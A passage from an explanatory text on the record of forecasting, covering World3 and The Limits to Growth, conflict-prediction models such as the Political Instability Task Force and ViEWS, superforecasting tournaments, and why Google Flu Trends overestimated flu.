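Meadows and colleagues repeatedly said they were offering scenarios, not forecasts. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the dates vague on purpose. They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing where or when it will land. They also said the model was valid only until growth ends, because people would change their behaviour during a collapse.

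However, *The Limits to Growth* also said that, without major changes, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This forecast is hard to score because the world has changed a great deal since 1972 and nobody said which changes would count as major. The book also made a simpler forecast, that readers could expect about 7 billion people by 2000 unless death rates rose sharply. The population was about 6.1 billion in 2000 and reached 7 billion in 2011.

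Many readers ignored the conditions. A critic summed up the book's conclusion as "a massive population crash" in Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*. According to Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth*, authors in the journal *Foreign Affairs* wrote that the Club of Rome had expected oil to run out by 1990. The date probably comes from the book's table of resources, which shows known oil reserves lasting 20 years if use kept growing at the same rate. The same row gives 50 years for reserves five times as large, and the standard run used a much larger 250-year supply. "Collapse" also sounded worse than the authors intended. Herrington (2022), who has compared World3 with data, explains that it meant later generations would be much worse off, not that humanity would die out.

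### The critics

In 1973 *Models of Doom*, by a group at the University of Sussex, argued that World3 underestimated technology. World3's defenders answer that *The Limits to Growth* includes runs with very optimistic technology, as the table above shows. But the improvements in those runs happen once and then stop, while growth continues. When the Sussex group let technology improve a little every year, the collapse could be put off indefinitely.

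When output keeps growing, a continuing fall in resource use per unit of output can matter more than a large one-time cut. If a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, cutting use per unit to a quarter would make it last 1,000 years at constant output. With output growing by 2% a year, it would run out in 152 years. If use per unit instead fell by 2.4% every year, total use would shrink by about 0.4% a year. All future use would then add up to 1/0.004 = 250 years' worth at today's rate, so the supply would never run out.

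Meadows and colleagues doubted that such progress could continue, because each step tends to cost more than the last. At one sugar factory, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. Rising costs are a good reason to doubt that progress will be steady in every industry, but they do not show how fast it will be. Meadows and colleagues' later work moved closer to the critics' view. In a run of the 2004 version of World3 with exceptionally fast technical progress, the rising cost of the technology leads to a decline but not a collapse.

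The economist William Nordhaus made a different complaint in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973), a review of Forrester's World2. He wrote that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a thesis by the researcher who now publishes as Gaya Herrington, reports the reply from Forrester and his colleagues. They said that they had used data to set the numbers in the model, and that Nordhaus had missed the feedback between equations by examining them one at a time. Nordhaus exaggerated, but choosing numbers that look reasonable does not show that the links between them are right, and the pollution curve in World3 had almost no data behind it.

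Hayes contrasts World3 with climate models, which also have stocks, flows and feedback and make projections decades ahead. Climate models rest mainly on well-understood physics, and hundreds of researchers have spent decades collecting measurements and estimating the errors. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, without a statistical analysis of its errors.

Other economists, including Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow, objected that World3 has no prices. As in Hayek's tin example, a higher price makes people use less of a scarce metal, look for more of it, and switch to other materials. Meadows and colleagues had included prices and substitutes in a separate model of chromium, in which the supply lasted 125 years, against 95 years by the simple formula. In World3 itself, though, scarcity appears only as a rise in the capital needed for extraction.

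In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich made a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon that the price of five metals would rise over the next ten years. Ehrlich lost, which seemed to settle the question in the economists' favour. Branderhorst points out that he was not part of the World3 team and would have won over some other decades. She also argues that governments have failed to make prices reflect the damage from pollution and still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. This argument is stronger for pollution than for metals, because a mine's owner can charge more as the ore runs out, but nobody owns the atmosphere. Leaving prices out of World3 therefore weakens the standard run, in which resources run short, more than the run that ends in pollution.

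### Small changes in the numbers

In 1976 P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh reported that small changes to some of World3's numbers greatly altered its results. Exponential growth makes this likely. Suppose that the world's factories produce goods worth a third of their own value each year, and that their owners reinvest 30% of this output. The stock of factories then gains 10% a year. If 7% of it also wears out each year, it grows by 3% a year and is 4.4 times as large after 50 years. If the owners reinvest a tenth more, or 33% of output, the stock grows by 4% a year and is 7.1 times as large after 50 years, which is about 60% more industry than in the first case.

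Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, later repeated their changes. He confirmed that the model was sensitive but still got overshoot and collapse. This is a fair defence of the general pattern, the claim Meadows and colleagues cared about most, but not of using the model to date the collapse. The pattern is also less secure than Turner's test suggests, because the Sussex group had removed the collapse by assuming steady technical progress, a different kind of change from the ones he repeated.

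### Comparing the runs with data

In 2008, Turner made the first detailed comparison of World3's runs with data. He compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three runs from the 1972 book: the standard run, one with a wide range of new technology, and one in which people deliberately stop growth. The standard run fitted best, and it did so again when he repeated the comparison in 2012 and 2014.

Branderhorst, whose thesis Turner supervised, expected the standard run to fit best again. She used the 2004 version of World3 and data available in 2019, and added the run with twice the resources to the comparison. For each of ten variables, she checked whether the latest figure was within 20% of each run's and whether its rate of change was within 50%. She also calculated the typical gap between run and data over the whole period. She counted how often each run was among the closest.

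| Run | Times among the closest |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive technology | 7 |
| Twice the resources | 6 |
| Standard run | 4 |
| Stabilised world | 3 |

These counts appeared in a 2021 journal article, *Update to limits to growth*, and many people took them as a sign that the world was on course for collapse. But the runs hardly differ before 2020, so several often tied, and Branderhorst noted that a few more years of data could reverse the order. The two leading runs also end very differently. In the run with twice the resources, a pollution crisis causes a steep fall, while the run with comprehensive technology shows only a moderate decline.

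Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) refitted the model in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. They changed 35 of its parameters one at a time, kept whatever brought the model closest to eight series of data from the past 50 years, and repeated the process until the improvements became tiny. This made the total error 18% lower than in the standard run. The refitted model still showed overshoot and collapse from a shortage of resources. Most peaks were higher and came a few years later, though industrial output peaked earlier. They put the start of the collapse between 2024 and 2030, but warned that the timing was unreliable.

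The fit was better for some variables but worse than the standard run's for food, resources and human welfare. Some of the new numbers are also strange enough to suggest overfitting. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months.

The refitted model still collapsed, which is also less surprising than it sounds. Nebel and colleagues changed the model's numbers but kept its feedback loops, in which industry depends on a fixed stock of resources. In such a model, new numbers can change the date of a collapse more easily than they can prevent it.

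The pollution measure is a problem in all these comparisons. World3's 1972 pollution variable stood for long-lived poisons such as lead, mercury and DDT. Branderhorst used carbon dioxide and plastic instead, and Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide does harm mainly by changing the climate, which World3 does not model, so a match between the two curves is weak evidence about whether the pollution crisis in the model will happen.

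### Why a good fit proves so little

Suppose two worlds start in 1970 with enough of a resource to last 250 years and 500 years at that year's rate of use. In both, use grows by 2% a year and industry peaks when half the supply is gone. By the formula above, the peak comes in about 2032 in the first world and 2060 in the second. Until 2032 their industries are identical. Models of both worlds would therefore fit perfect data up to 2026 exactly, and so would a third model in which people find substitutes and industry never peaks.

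In every run of World3, most variables grew between 1970 and 2000. Extending the earlier trends in a straight line would also have matched the real growth over that period. Turner and Branderhorst ranked the runs against one another and did not compare them with a baseline such as "each trend continues", so their results do not show whether World3 forecasts better than simple extrapolation.

The most informative comparisons are for variables that had already started to change direction in the model runs. Branderhorst found two, the death rate and food per person. The death rate was rising in every run by the time of her latest data, but the real death rate was not. Food per person was higher in reality than in any run, and its rate of change was far from that in every run. Nebel and colleagues saw possible signs of a change in direction in the higher death rate of 2020 and in declines in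 welfare and education, but the pandemic was the obvious cause. The death rate fell back afterwards, and by 2023 the United Nations' index of human development was above its 2019 level.

### The dates so far

Readers of the standard run disagree about when its industrial output peaks. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) puts the peak at 2010 in the 1972 book and at about 2018 in the technical report that followed. Resilience gives a more common reading, in which industrial output falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s.

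The peaks projected for 2010 and 2018 did not happen. According to the International Monetary Fund, the world economy grew by about 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, and industrial output also grew. A peak in the mid-2020s is still possible, because a single year's figures would not show it, but there was no sign of a collapse by the end of 2025.

The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Population growth has slowed to less than half its 1970 rate because people are having fewer children. In the standard run, growth ends because hunger and failing health services push up the death rate. Average life expectancy has actually risen, from the 53 years given in the book to about 73. If low birth rates did make the population start to fall in the 2030s, the standard run would be correct about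 the date but not the cause.

Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, made an explicit forecast in 2012, using a different model to project the world to 2052. He expected consumption to level off around the middle of the century, with a shrinking population and a damaged environment, but he did not expect overshoot and collapse.

Warm, who works alone and published his results on a blog sympathetic to the book, tried to make World3's dates fit events. When he ran the model with Nebel and colleagues' numbers, industry slumped in 2025 or earlier, which he acknowledged had not happened. He attributed the error to the pandemic's effect on their data. He then raised the starting amount of resources by about a fifth, which made the model match world motor vehicle production and moved the peak to about the present. A modeller can make an adjustment like this every time a predicted date passes, so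 the model will always fit the past. Warm tried three different amounts of resources and found that motor vehicle production could still follow any of the three resulting curves, depending on what happens between 2026 and 2028.

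## Can wars and uprisings be forecast?

A forecast of war can be shown to be right or wrong because a war usually has a starting year and a death toll. The Club of Rome's modellers, by contrast, left the date of the collapse vague. In 1962 Clotworthy hoped for a running index of how stable each government was, and within two years the US Army was paying social scientists to work on something similar.

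### Camelot and the hamlets

The Army began Project Camelot in 1964. Its full name was Methods for Predicting and Influencing Social Change and Internal War Potential. The Special Operations Research Office at American University in Washington was to receive $4–6 million over three or four years, an unprecedented sum for social science. Its researchers would spend months in countries such as Bolivia, Iran and Thailand and put what they learned into a computer database. They would then use a general model of society to work out how close a country was to internal war and what its government could do about it. The office hoped eventually to automate the predictions.

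In 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist who had advised Project Camelot, approached Chilean academics without telling them that the Army was paying. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, had turned down an invitation to a Camelot conference, and he showed them the letter. The Chilean press reported the story, and the Defense Department cancelled the project on 8 July, before it had produced any forecasts. Camelot therefore doesn't show whether such a model could work. It failed because it combined forecasting with a plan to influence other countries, and people who might have answered a scholar's questions did not want to help a foreign army influence their own.

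From 1967, American advisers rated each of South Vietnam's roughly 12,000 hamlets every month for the Hamlet Evaluation System. They scored 18 indicators, half about security and half about development, and a computer in Saigon combined the scores into grades from A to E, with V for hamlets the Viet Cong controlled. The grades estimated who controlled the countryside at the time. At the end of 1967, they placed about two-thirds of the population in "relatively secure" places. A month later, in the Tet Offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities.

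An adviser responsible for dozens of hamlets could visit only some of them in a month, often spoke no Vietnamese, and knew that his superiors wanted to see progress. Simulmatics was among the firms that studied the system's reliability. In a revised version in 1970, advisers answered factual questions and a computer calculated the scores using weights the advisers did not know, which made it harder to inflate the grades. By then, 93% of the rural population was rated as living in relatively secure hamlets, which may have been roughly accurate. But the hamlet grades could not have shown the threat from the tanks and regular divisions with which North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

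### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Suppose that 30 of the world's 190 or so countries are at war, and that each year three of those wars end and three new ones begin elsewhere. A forecaster who predicts no change gets 184 countries right, or 97%. She correctly names 27 of the next year's 30 wars, but misses all three that begin and all three that end.

High accuracy figures for conflict forecasts should be read with care. In a review of the field for a UN audience, the American political scientist Schrodt (2018) noted that conflict's tendency to repeat has a huge effect, and that the challenge is to predict when conflicts start and stop. He also found that models looking 6 to 24 months ahead consistently reach 80 to 85% accuracy, mostly with very few variables, and called this a "speed limit".

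### Four facts about a country

The best-known model of how conflicts start comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics that began work in 1994. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) counted 141 civil wars, genocides, and sudden collapses of democracy or central authority between 1955 and 2003. New ones began in only 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

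Because these events are so rare, Goldstone and colleagues used a method from medicine, where researchers studying an uncommon cancer compare each patient with several similar healthy people. They matched each of 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year, and looked for differences two years before the onset. They tried a large number of variables and kept four.

| Two years earlier | Odds of instability multiplied by |
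|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factions, compared with full autocracy | 37 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | 22 |
| High rather than low infant mortality (75th against 25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| State discrimination against a minority | 1.9 |

A partial democracy with factions holds competitive elections, but its rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The multiplier of 37 is imprecise (plausibly anywhere from about 14 to 100), but the effect is clearly large. Infant mortality matters mainly as a sign of how well a state functions.

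The four-variable model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. A rival model with ten variables, including mountains, oil and ethnic diversity, correctly classified 71% of each. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the four-variable model, though the team had expected to need something complicated.

### Why most of the alarms are false

One case in four in the matched sample was an onset, but in the real world the rate is closer to one in fifty. Suppose 160 countries are at peace and three of them will have an onset in a given year. A model that catches 80% of onsets and wrongly flags 20% of the other countries would, on average, catch 2.4 onsets and raise 31.4 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

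| Quiet countries wrongly flagged | False alarms per year | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.4 | 7% |
| 10% | 15.7 | 13% |
| 5% | 7.9 | 23% |
| 1.5% | 2.4 | 50% |

The results of Goldstone and colleagues' own test almost exactly matched the first row. They simulated forecasts for 1995 to 2004, re-estimating the model each year from earlier data and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries. The forecasts caught 18 of 21 onsets but raised 233 false alarms, so 18 of the 251 alarms (7%) were right. The model classified 81% of country-years correctly, while always forecasting stability would have been right 98% of the time but missed every onset.

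The false alarms are more reasonable than they look. Fourteen of the 21 onsets came from the riskiest tenth of countries, which implies a risk of about 11% a year for that group. If a country stays at that level, the chance of an onset is about 45% over five years and 70% over ten. Those figures are close to what the team estimated from the histories of countries that entered the top tenth. When the model forecast four years ahead instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75%. The model relies on conditions that change slowly, so it is much better at identifying which countries are in danger than at predicting when an onset will occur.

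The test is weakened because the team chose its four variables after seeing data from the whole period, including most of the test decade. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's accuracy peaked in that decade and was relatively poor afterwards. They attribute the decline to a structural break, meaning that the causes of instability changed over time. They do not think the Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies that the model rated as safe, are enough to explain it. Some overfitting would produce the same pattern, and with so few onsets it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

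### Why uprisings surprise the people in them

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why some uprisings might be impossible to forecast even with excellent data. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join if one person is already rioting, one if two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one companion instead needs two, the first person riots alone. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

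The economist Timur Kuran applied this to the revolutions of 1989. People under a dictatorship hide what they think, so nobody, including the secret police, knows how many are ready to join an uprising. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. In reply, 76% said it had surprised them completely and 5% said they had expected it. Models based on infant mortality and regime type contain no information about these hidden views. Posts and messages might reveal some of them, but people who fear the police have reason to be careful there too.

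### Reading the news by machine

Variables that change slowly cannot show that a crisis is reaching a critical point this month. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) to supply variables that change faster. Its software read millions of news stories and turned each report into a record of who did what to whom, and on what date. For example, "Police arrested 40 protesters in Dhaka" is recorded as an actor, a target and a type of action. Each type of action has a score, from −10 for a military attack to +10 for the friendliest acts. Adding up a month's scores gives a measure of how hostile the government and its opponents have become. ICEWS at first covered 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific and forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic violence, and domestic and international crises.

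For the programme, a Duke University team forecast conflict month by month, six months ahead. Ward and colleagues (2013) reported that their model was about as accurate on new months as on the ten years of data used to build it, which is a good sign that it was not overfitted. But data like these count an insurgency in every month it lasts, so much of the accuracy comes from predicting that existing wars will continue. News reports of clashes and killings also make prediction easier, because they often describe the early stages of the war that the model is meant to predict, and diplomats will already have read them.

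Automated records have their own errors. Software can count one bombing several times if several agencies report it, and reporters write more about places that are already in the news. So a rise in recorded violence may be partly a rise in coverage.

### ViEWS and the rule that was hard to beat

The Violence Early-Warning System, or ViEWS, is the main public successor to these projects. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues (2019) designed it at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) so that anyone could inspect the method and the forecasts. It now predicts monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, up to three years ahead, for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 km across.

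Anyone can therefore score ViEWS, and its makers have invited others to make better forecasts. In the first competition, teams forecast how the number of deaths in African countries would change between October 2020 and March 2021. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reported that models could learn to predict changes better than a baseline. But on the usual measures, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change, as Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. Even sophisticated models failed to predict wars that broke out in previously peaceful places.

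In the second competition, 13 teams had to forecast a range of possible death tolls with probabilities. A single number leaves out what an aid agency most needs to know. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths have the same average, 1.2, but only the second calls for a contingency plan. The organisers used a score related to the Brier score but designed for quantities. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the score is the size of the error.

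They also scored some very simple rules on past years. One, which they named Conflictology, forecasts each month of the coming year by treating a country's last twelve monthly death tolls as equally likely outcomes.

| Average score per country and month | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24 | 121 | 54 | 57 |
| Same as the latest month | 20 | 131 | 679 | 158 |
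| Conflictology | 14 | 124 | 50 | 49 |

In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, Conflictology did slightly worse than a forecast of peace everywhere. Forecasts can also fail when a war stops. "Same as the latest month" did very badly in 2023, almost certainly because its latest data were from October 2022, when there was heavy fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray war. A truce halted that fighting in November.

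The real contest covered July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, more than halfway through, Conflictology was ahead of every team's model, both for countries and for the smaller squares, according to PRIO, though some teams were close behind. At that point, neither machine learning nor the hundred or so variables that the organisers supplied had produced more accurate forecasts than a country's last twelve death tolls alone.

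In December 2025 PRIO (2025) published the ViEWS forecasts for 2026, the highest of which were 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan. PRIO noted that ViEWS had named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Since most wars last for years, a fair test would compare this record with a forecast that simply repeats the previous year's ten deadliest countries, but PRIO does not report that comparison. The forecast for Ukraine was less than half of the 59,600 deaths recorded there so far in 2025, partly because it averages over possible futures, including some in which the war ends, and partly because, as PRIO acknowledges, the forecasts tend to be conservative.

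Hegre and other researchers made longer forecasts in 2011, expecting the share of countries with an internal armed conflict to fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. PRIO's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* checked the first nine years and found the forecasts reasonably accurate, more so for major wars than for small ones, though they missed some important regional shifts. The expected decline has not happened since then either. The Uppsala researchers counted more conflicts in 2025 than in any other year since the Second World War, and about 244,600 deaths, the most since 1994, according to *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026).

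A newer paper, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), tests whether language models can predict if deaths in five wars, including those in Sudan, Myanmar and Ukraine, will rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next two weeks. Deaths rose that much in 21% of its 310 cases. At that base rate, a forecaster with the same 80% hit rate and 20% false alarm rate as before would be right in about half of her alarms instead of 7%.

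### Experts, and the amateurs who beat them

Governments mostly rely on people for these judgements. Tetlock's 284 experts made their forecasts over some two decades from the mid-1980s, and overall they did no better than guessing. He usually asked them whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease, so that he could compare their answers with crude rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. The rules did better. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and well-informed outsiders did about as well as specialists in a region. The experts beat chance on questions about the next year or so, but were close to chance at around five years.

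In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament to find out whether anyone could make better forecasts. Five academic teams gave daily probabilities for about 500 questions, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Most questions closed within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the project's combined forecasts beat those of the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

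Because the project assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, it could measure what helped:

- About an hour of training, which taught people among other things to start from the base rate, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years.
- Working in teams made forecasts about 23% more accurate in the first year.
- Combining forecasts helped most when the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%.

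The last step sounds like cheating. If p is the average probability, the adjusted figure is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, an average forecast of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment is reasonable if the forecasters have different evidence, because ten people who each have a separate reason to say 70% know more together than any of them does alone. If they have all read the same article, the adjustment only makes the combined forecast overconfident.

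At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of them kept the status the next year, far more than would be expected by luck, though the project also put them in elite teams, which helped. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. Developers of AI forecasters now use superforecasters as the human standard. A popular claim that they beat intelligence analysts who had secret information by 30% is less solid. The comparison used a refined method of combining the volunteers' forecasts, while the analysts' forecasts were prices in their own prediction market, and some of the gap came from the combining method.

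The tournament also avoided part of the problem that the Task Force faced, because somebody had already noticed each situation and written a question about it. A model of instability has to rate every country every year, including those that nobody is worried about.

### What is a weak warning worth?

Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, asked researchers to lower their expectations. Wars come from many groups reacting to one another, the rules of politics change over time, and there are few past cases to learn from. More data and more powerful algorithms do not remove these difficulties. Cederman and Weidmann see more promise in narrow forecasts and in using predictions to test theories of conflict.

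An old result suggests that the timing of wars is hard to forecast. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who had tried to calculate the weather by hand before computers existed, counted how many wars broke out in each year from 1500 to 1931. If outbreaks came at random at a constant rate, 216 of the 432 years should have had none and 52 should have had two. The actual figures were 223 and 48. The number of wars that began worldwide in one year was almost no help in predicting the number for the next. It may still be possible to forecast where wars will begin, as Goldstone and colleagues did. Recent work also forecasts only a short time ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares a new method with ViEWS, forecasts six months ahead on the grounds that twelve months is probably too far ahead to forecast from recent fighting.

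Early warning can be worthwhile even if only 7% of alarms are right. Goldstone and colleagues' model would have produced about 14 alarms for each onset it caught. If mediation and aid cost $20 million per alarm, that is $280 million per onset. In 2004 the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put the cost of a typical civil war at about $64 billion, so the programme would pay for itself if it prevented one such war for about every 230 onsets the model caught. This estimate is too favourable, because some of the onsets were coups that killed few people. Nobody knows how often mediation works, either. The calculation also assumes that the response is cheap and harmless, and a 7% chance doesn't justify sending troops into a country or publicly frightening off its investors.

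Some false alarms may also point to real danger. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that wrongly predicted violence in north-eastern Nigeria when the jihadist group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. The retreat was short-lived and the long-term risk remained, so aid sent there would not have been wasted. The argument is fair, but forecasters could use it to excuse any false alarm unless they say beforehand how long the risk will last.

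Researchers do not yet know whether warnings change anything. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use the ViEWS forecasts, but that political sensitivities keep the researchers from learning what role the forecasts play. The exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that aims to build the forecasts into a fixed rule for releasing money before a food crisis. This rule would let researchers compare districts just above its threshold with districts just below it to find out whether the early money helped.

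## Why did Google Flu Trends go wrong?

Flu forecasters get far more practice than people who forecast wars, because flu returns every winter and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks it every week. Nearly 3,000 clinics and other providers tell the CDC what share of their patients have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes the national and regional percentages after a delay of one to two weeks. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used Google searches to estimate the same percentages within about a day. This was a nowcast, meaning an estimate of current flu levels rather than a forecast of future ones.

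### Fifty million searches and four winters

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009), by five researchers at Google and one at the CDC, explains how Google Flu Trends was built. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. A computer then tested every search on its own, not just those about flu, as a predictor of the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in each of nine regions. This meant fitting 450 million small models. The computer then ranked the searches by how closely they followed the official figures.

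To decide how many searches to keep, the team added them up from the top of the list and checked each total against weeks they had held back. The fit was best with 45 searches, all of which seemed to concern flu, its complications or its remedies. The fit dropped steeply when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations". Of the 55 searches after the first 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, which is played during flu season.

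The 45 searches together give one number, Q, the share of a region's searches that are about flu. The model uses it to estimate P, the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The team estimated the two constants, β₀ and β₁, from 1,152 data points, covering 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. If β₁ were 1, doubling the odds that a search was about flu would double the odds that a visit was, so an estimate of 4% would become about 7.7%. The formula doesn't account for why people search, so a search by a healthy person who is worried about flu counts the same as a search by a sick person.

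On 42 later weeks that the team had kept aside for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that the system was not a replacement for the CDC's network, and that a panic among healthy people or the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause false alarms.

Screening 50 million searches against 1,152 data points risks overfitting. Using nine regions gave some protection, since a search that matches one region by luck will seldom match all nine. But all nine regions had winter at the same time, the data came from only four flu seasons, and the CDC supplied no figures for the weeks between them. So any search that became more common as flu spread each winter could score well, even if it had no connection with flu.

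### The summer flu it missed

In the spring of 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States from Mexico. Its first wave came at a time of year for which the model had no data. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found that the model's estimates from late March to early August had a correlation of only 0.29 with official figures, even with two weeks of intense news coverage excluded.

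*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) shows how far Google's estimates fell short in the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. At the peak, 2.7% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate was 1.5%. The paper also compared how far each series rose above its normal level for the time of year, and by this measure the model picked up about 3% of the wave. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

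The choice of searches explains much of this. The screening had favoured searches that go with flu in an ordinary winter, and 42% of the model's search volume was for complications of flu. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the official flu figures would have suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed those figures closely.

In September 2009, Google launched a revised model that used about 160 searches. Of these, 72% contained the word "flu", up from 14% in the original model. The revised model's estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the official data for the first wave, but Google had used that wave to build it. The autumn wave was a better test, and the model did well, estimating a peak of 7.1% against the official 7.7%.

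### Twice the official figure

The revised model then ran unchanged for four years. In the winter of 2012–13, flu came early and was severe. For the week starting 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56% of doctor visits, compared with the CDC's 4.52%, according to a paper by Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues in *Google Disease Trends*. Google's estimated peak also came three weeks after the real one.

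That winter was the worst, but the estimates had been too high for some time. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, they exceeded the CDC's figure in 100 of 108 weeks. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was 2.86% and the CDC's was 1.74%. This 64% error drew little attention because there was so little flu.

Olson and colleagues compared how well each model matched official figures during the period used to build it and afterwards. The table gives R², the share of week-to-week variation that the model's estimates and the official figures have in common.

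| Area | First model, building period | First model, afterwards | Second model, building period | Second model, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The fit got worse in five of the six comparisons. Overfitting would cause this, but so would a change in how people searched. R² is also a lenient measure because it can be high even when all the estimates are too high, as can the correlation that the Simulmatics scientists reported for the Kennedy vote. For the 2012–13 season alone, the national R² was 0.90, but Google's estimates implied an epidemic 2.7 times as large as the official one.

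### Was it the news, or Google itself?

Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy newspaper and television coverage of the flu that winter, which they thought had led worried but healthy people to search for it. Google already had software to detect and remove sudden bursts of searches, but the engineers had designed it for bursts of three to seven days, the usual length of a news story, so it did not catch a surge that lasted all season.

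David Lazer, a political scientist, and three colleagues doubted that heavy media coverage explained the errors. They had published a diagnosis in *Science* in March 2014 and defended it in a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. They pointed out that the estimates were already far too high in 2011–12, before the heavy coverage. They also argued that bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had caused bigger media panics, and that the second model had worked adequately during both.

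The first objection is strong, but the second is weaker than it looks. Google had built the second model with data from both periods, so the screening would have tended to reject searches that soared during a panic. The model's fit to old panics is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. Cook and colleagues also accepted that news could distort the estimates, since they left out two weeks in the spring of 2009 because of the media attention.

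Lazer and colleagues suspected changes to Google's own search engine. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who looked up flu out of curiosity might now click on a suggested search for flu treatments, adding a flu search even though they weren't sick. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu did rise and fall with Flu Trends' errors. Google changed its search engine constantly, and its official blog listed 86 changes for June and July 2012 alone.

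This structural break had an unusual cause. Google's engineers were improving the search engine to please users and sell advertising, and they had no reason to keep it stable for a flu model. Anyone who uses data from a company's product has the same problem, including the researchers who counted tweets to predict elections. The numbers may change because people behave differently or because the company changed its product, and an outsider often can't tell which.

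The evidence that the search engine was to blame is circumstantial, though. The timing is suggestive and some searches correlated with the errors, but nobody outside Google could rerun the model with and without the suspect searches.

### A secret list

Google never published the 45 searches that Flu Trends used, so outsiders could not check them. Copeland and colleagues wrote that Google kept the list private because curious readers would have typed in the searches and distorted the estimates. When the service started in 2008, the New York Times printed one of the searches as an example, and the number of people making that search rose immediately.

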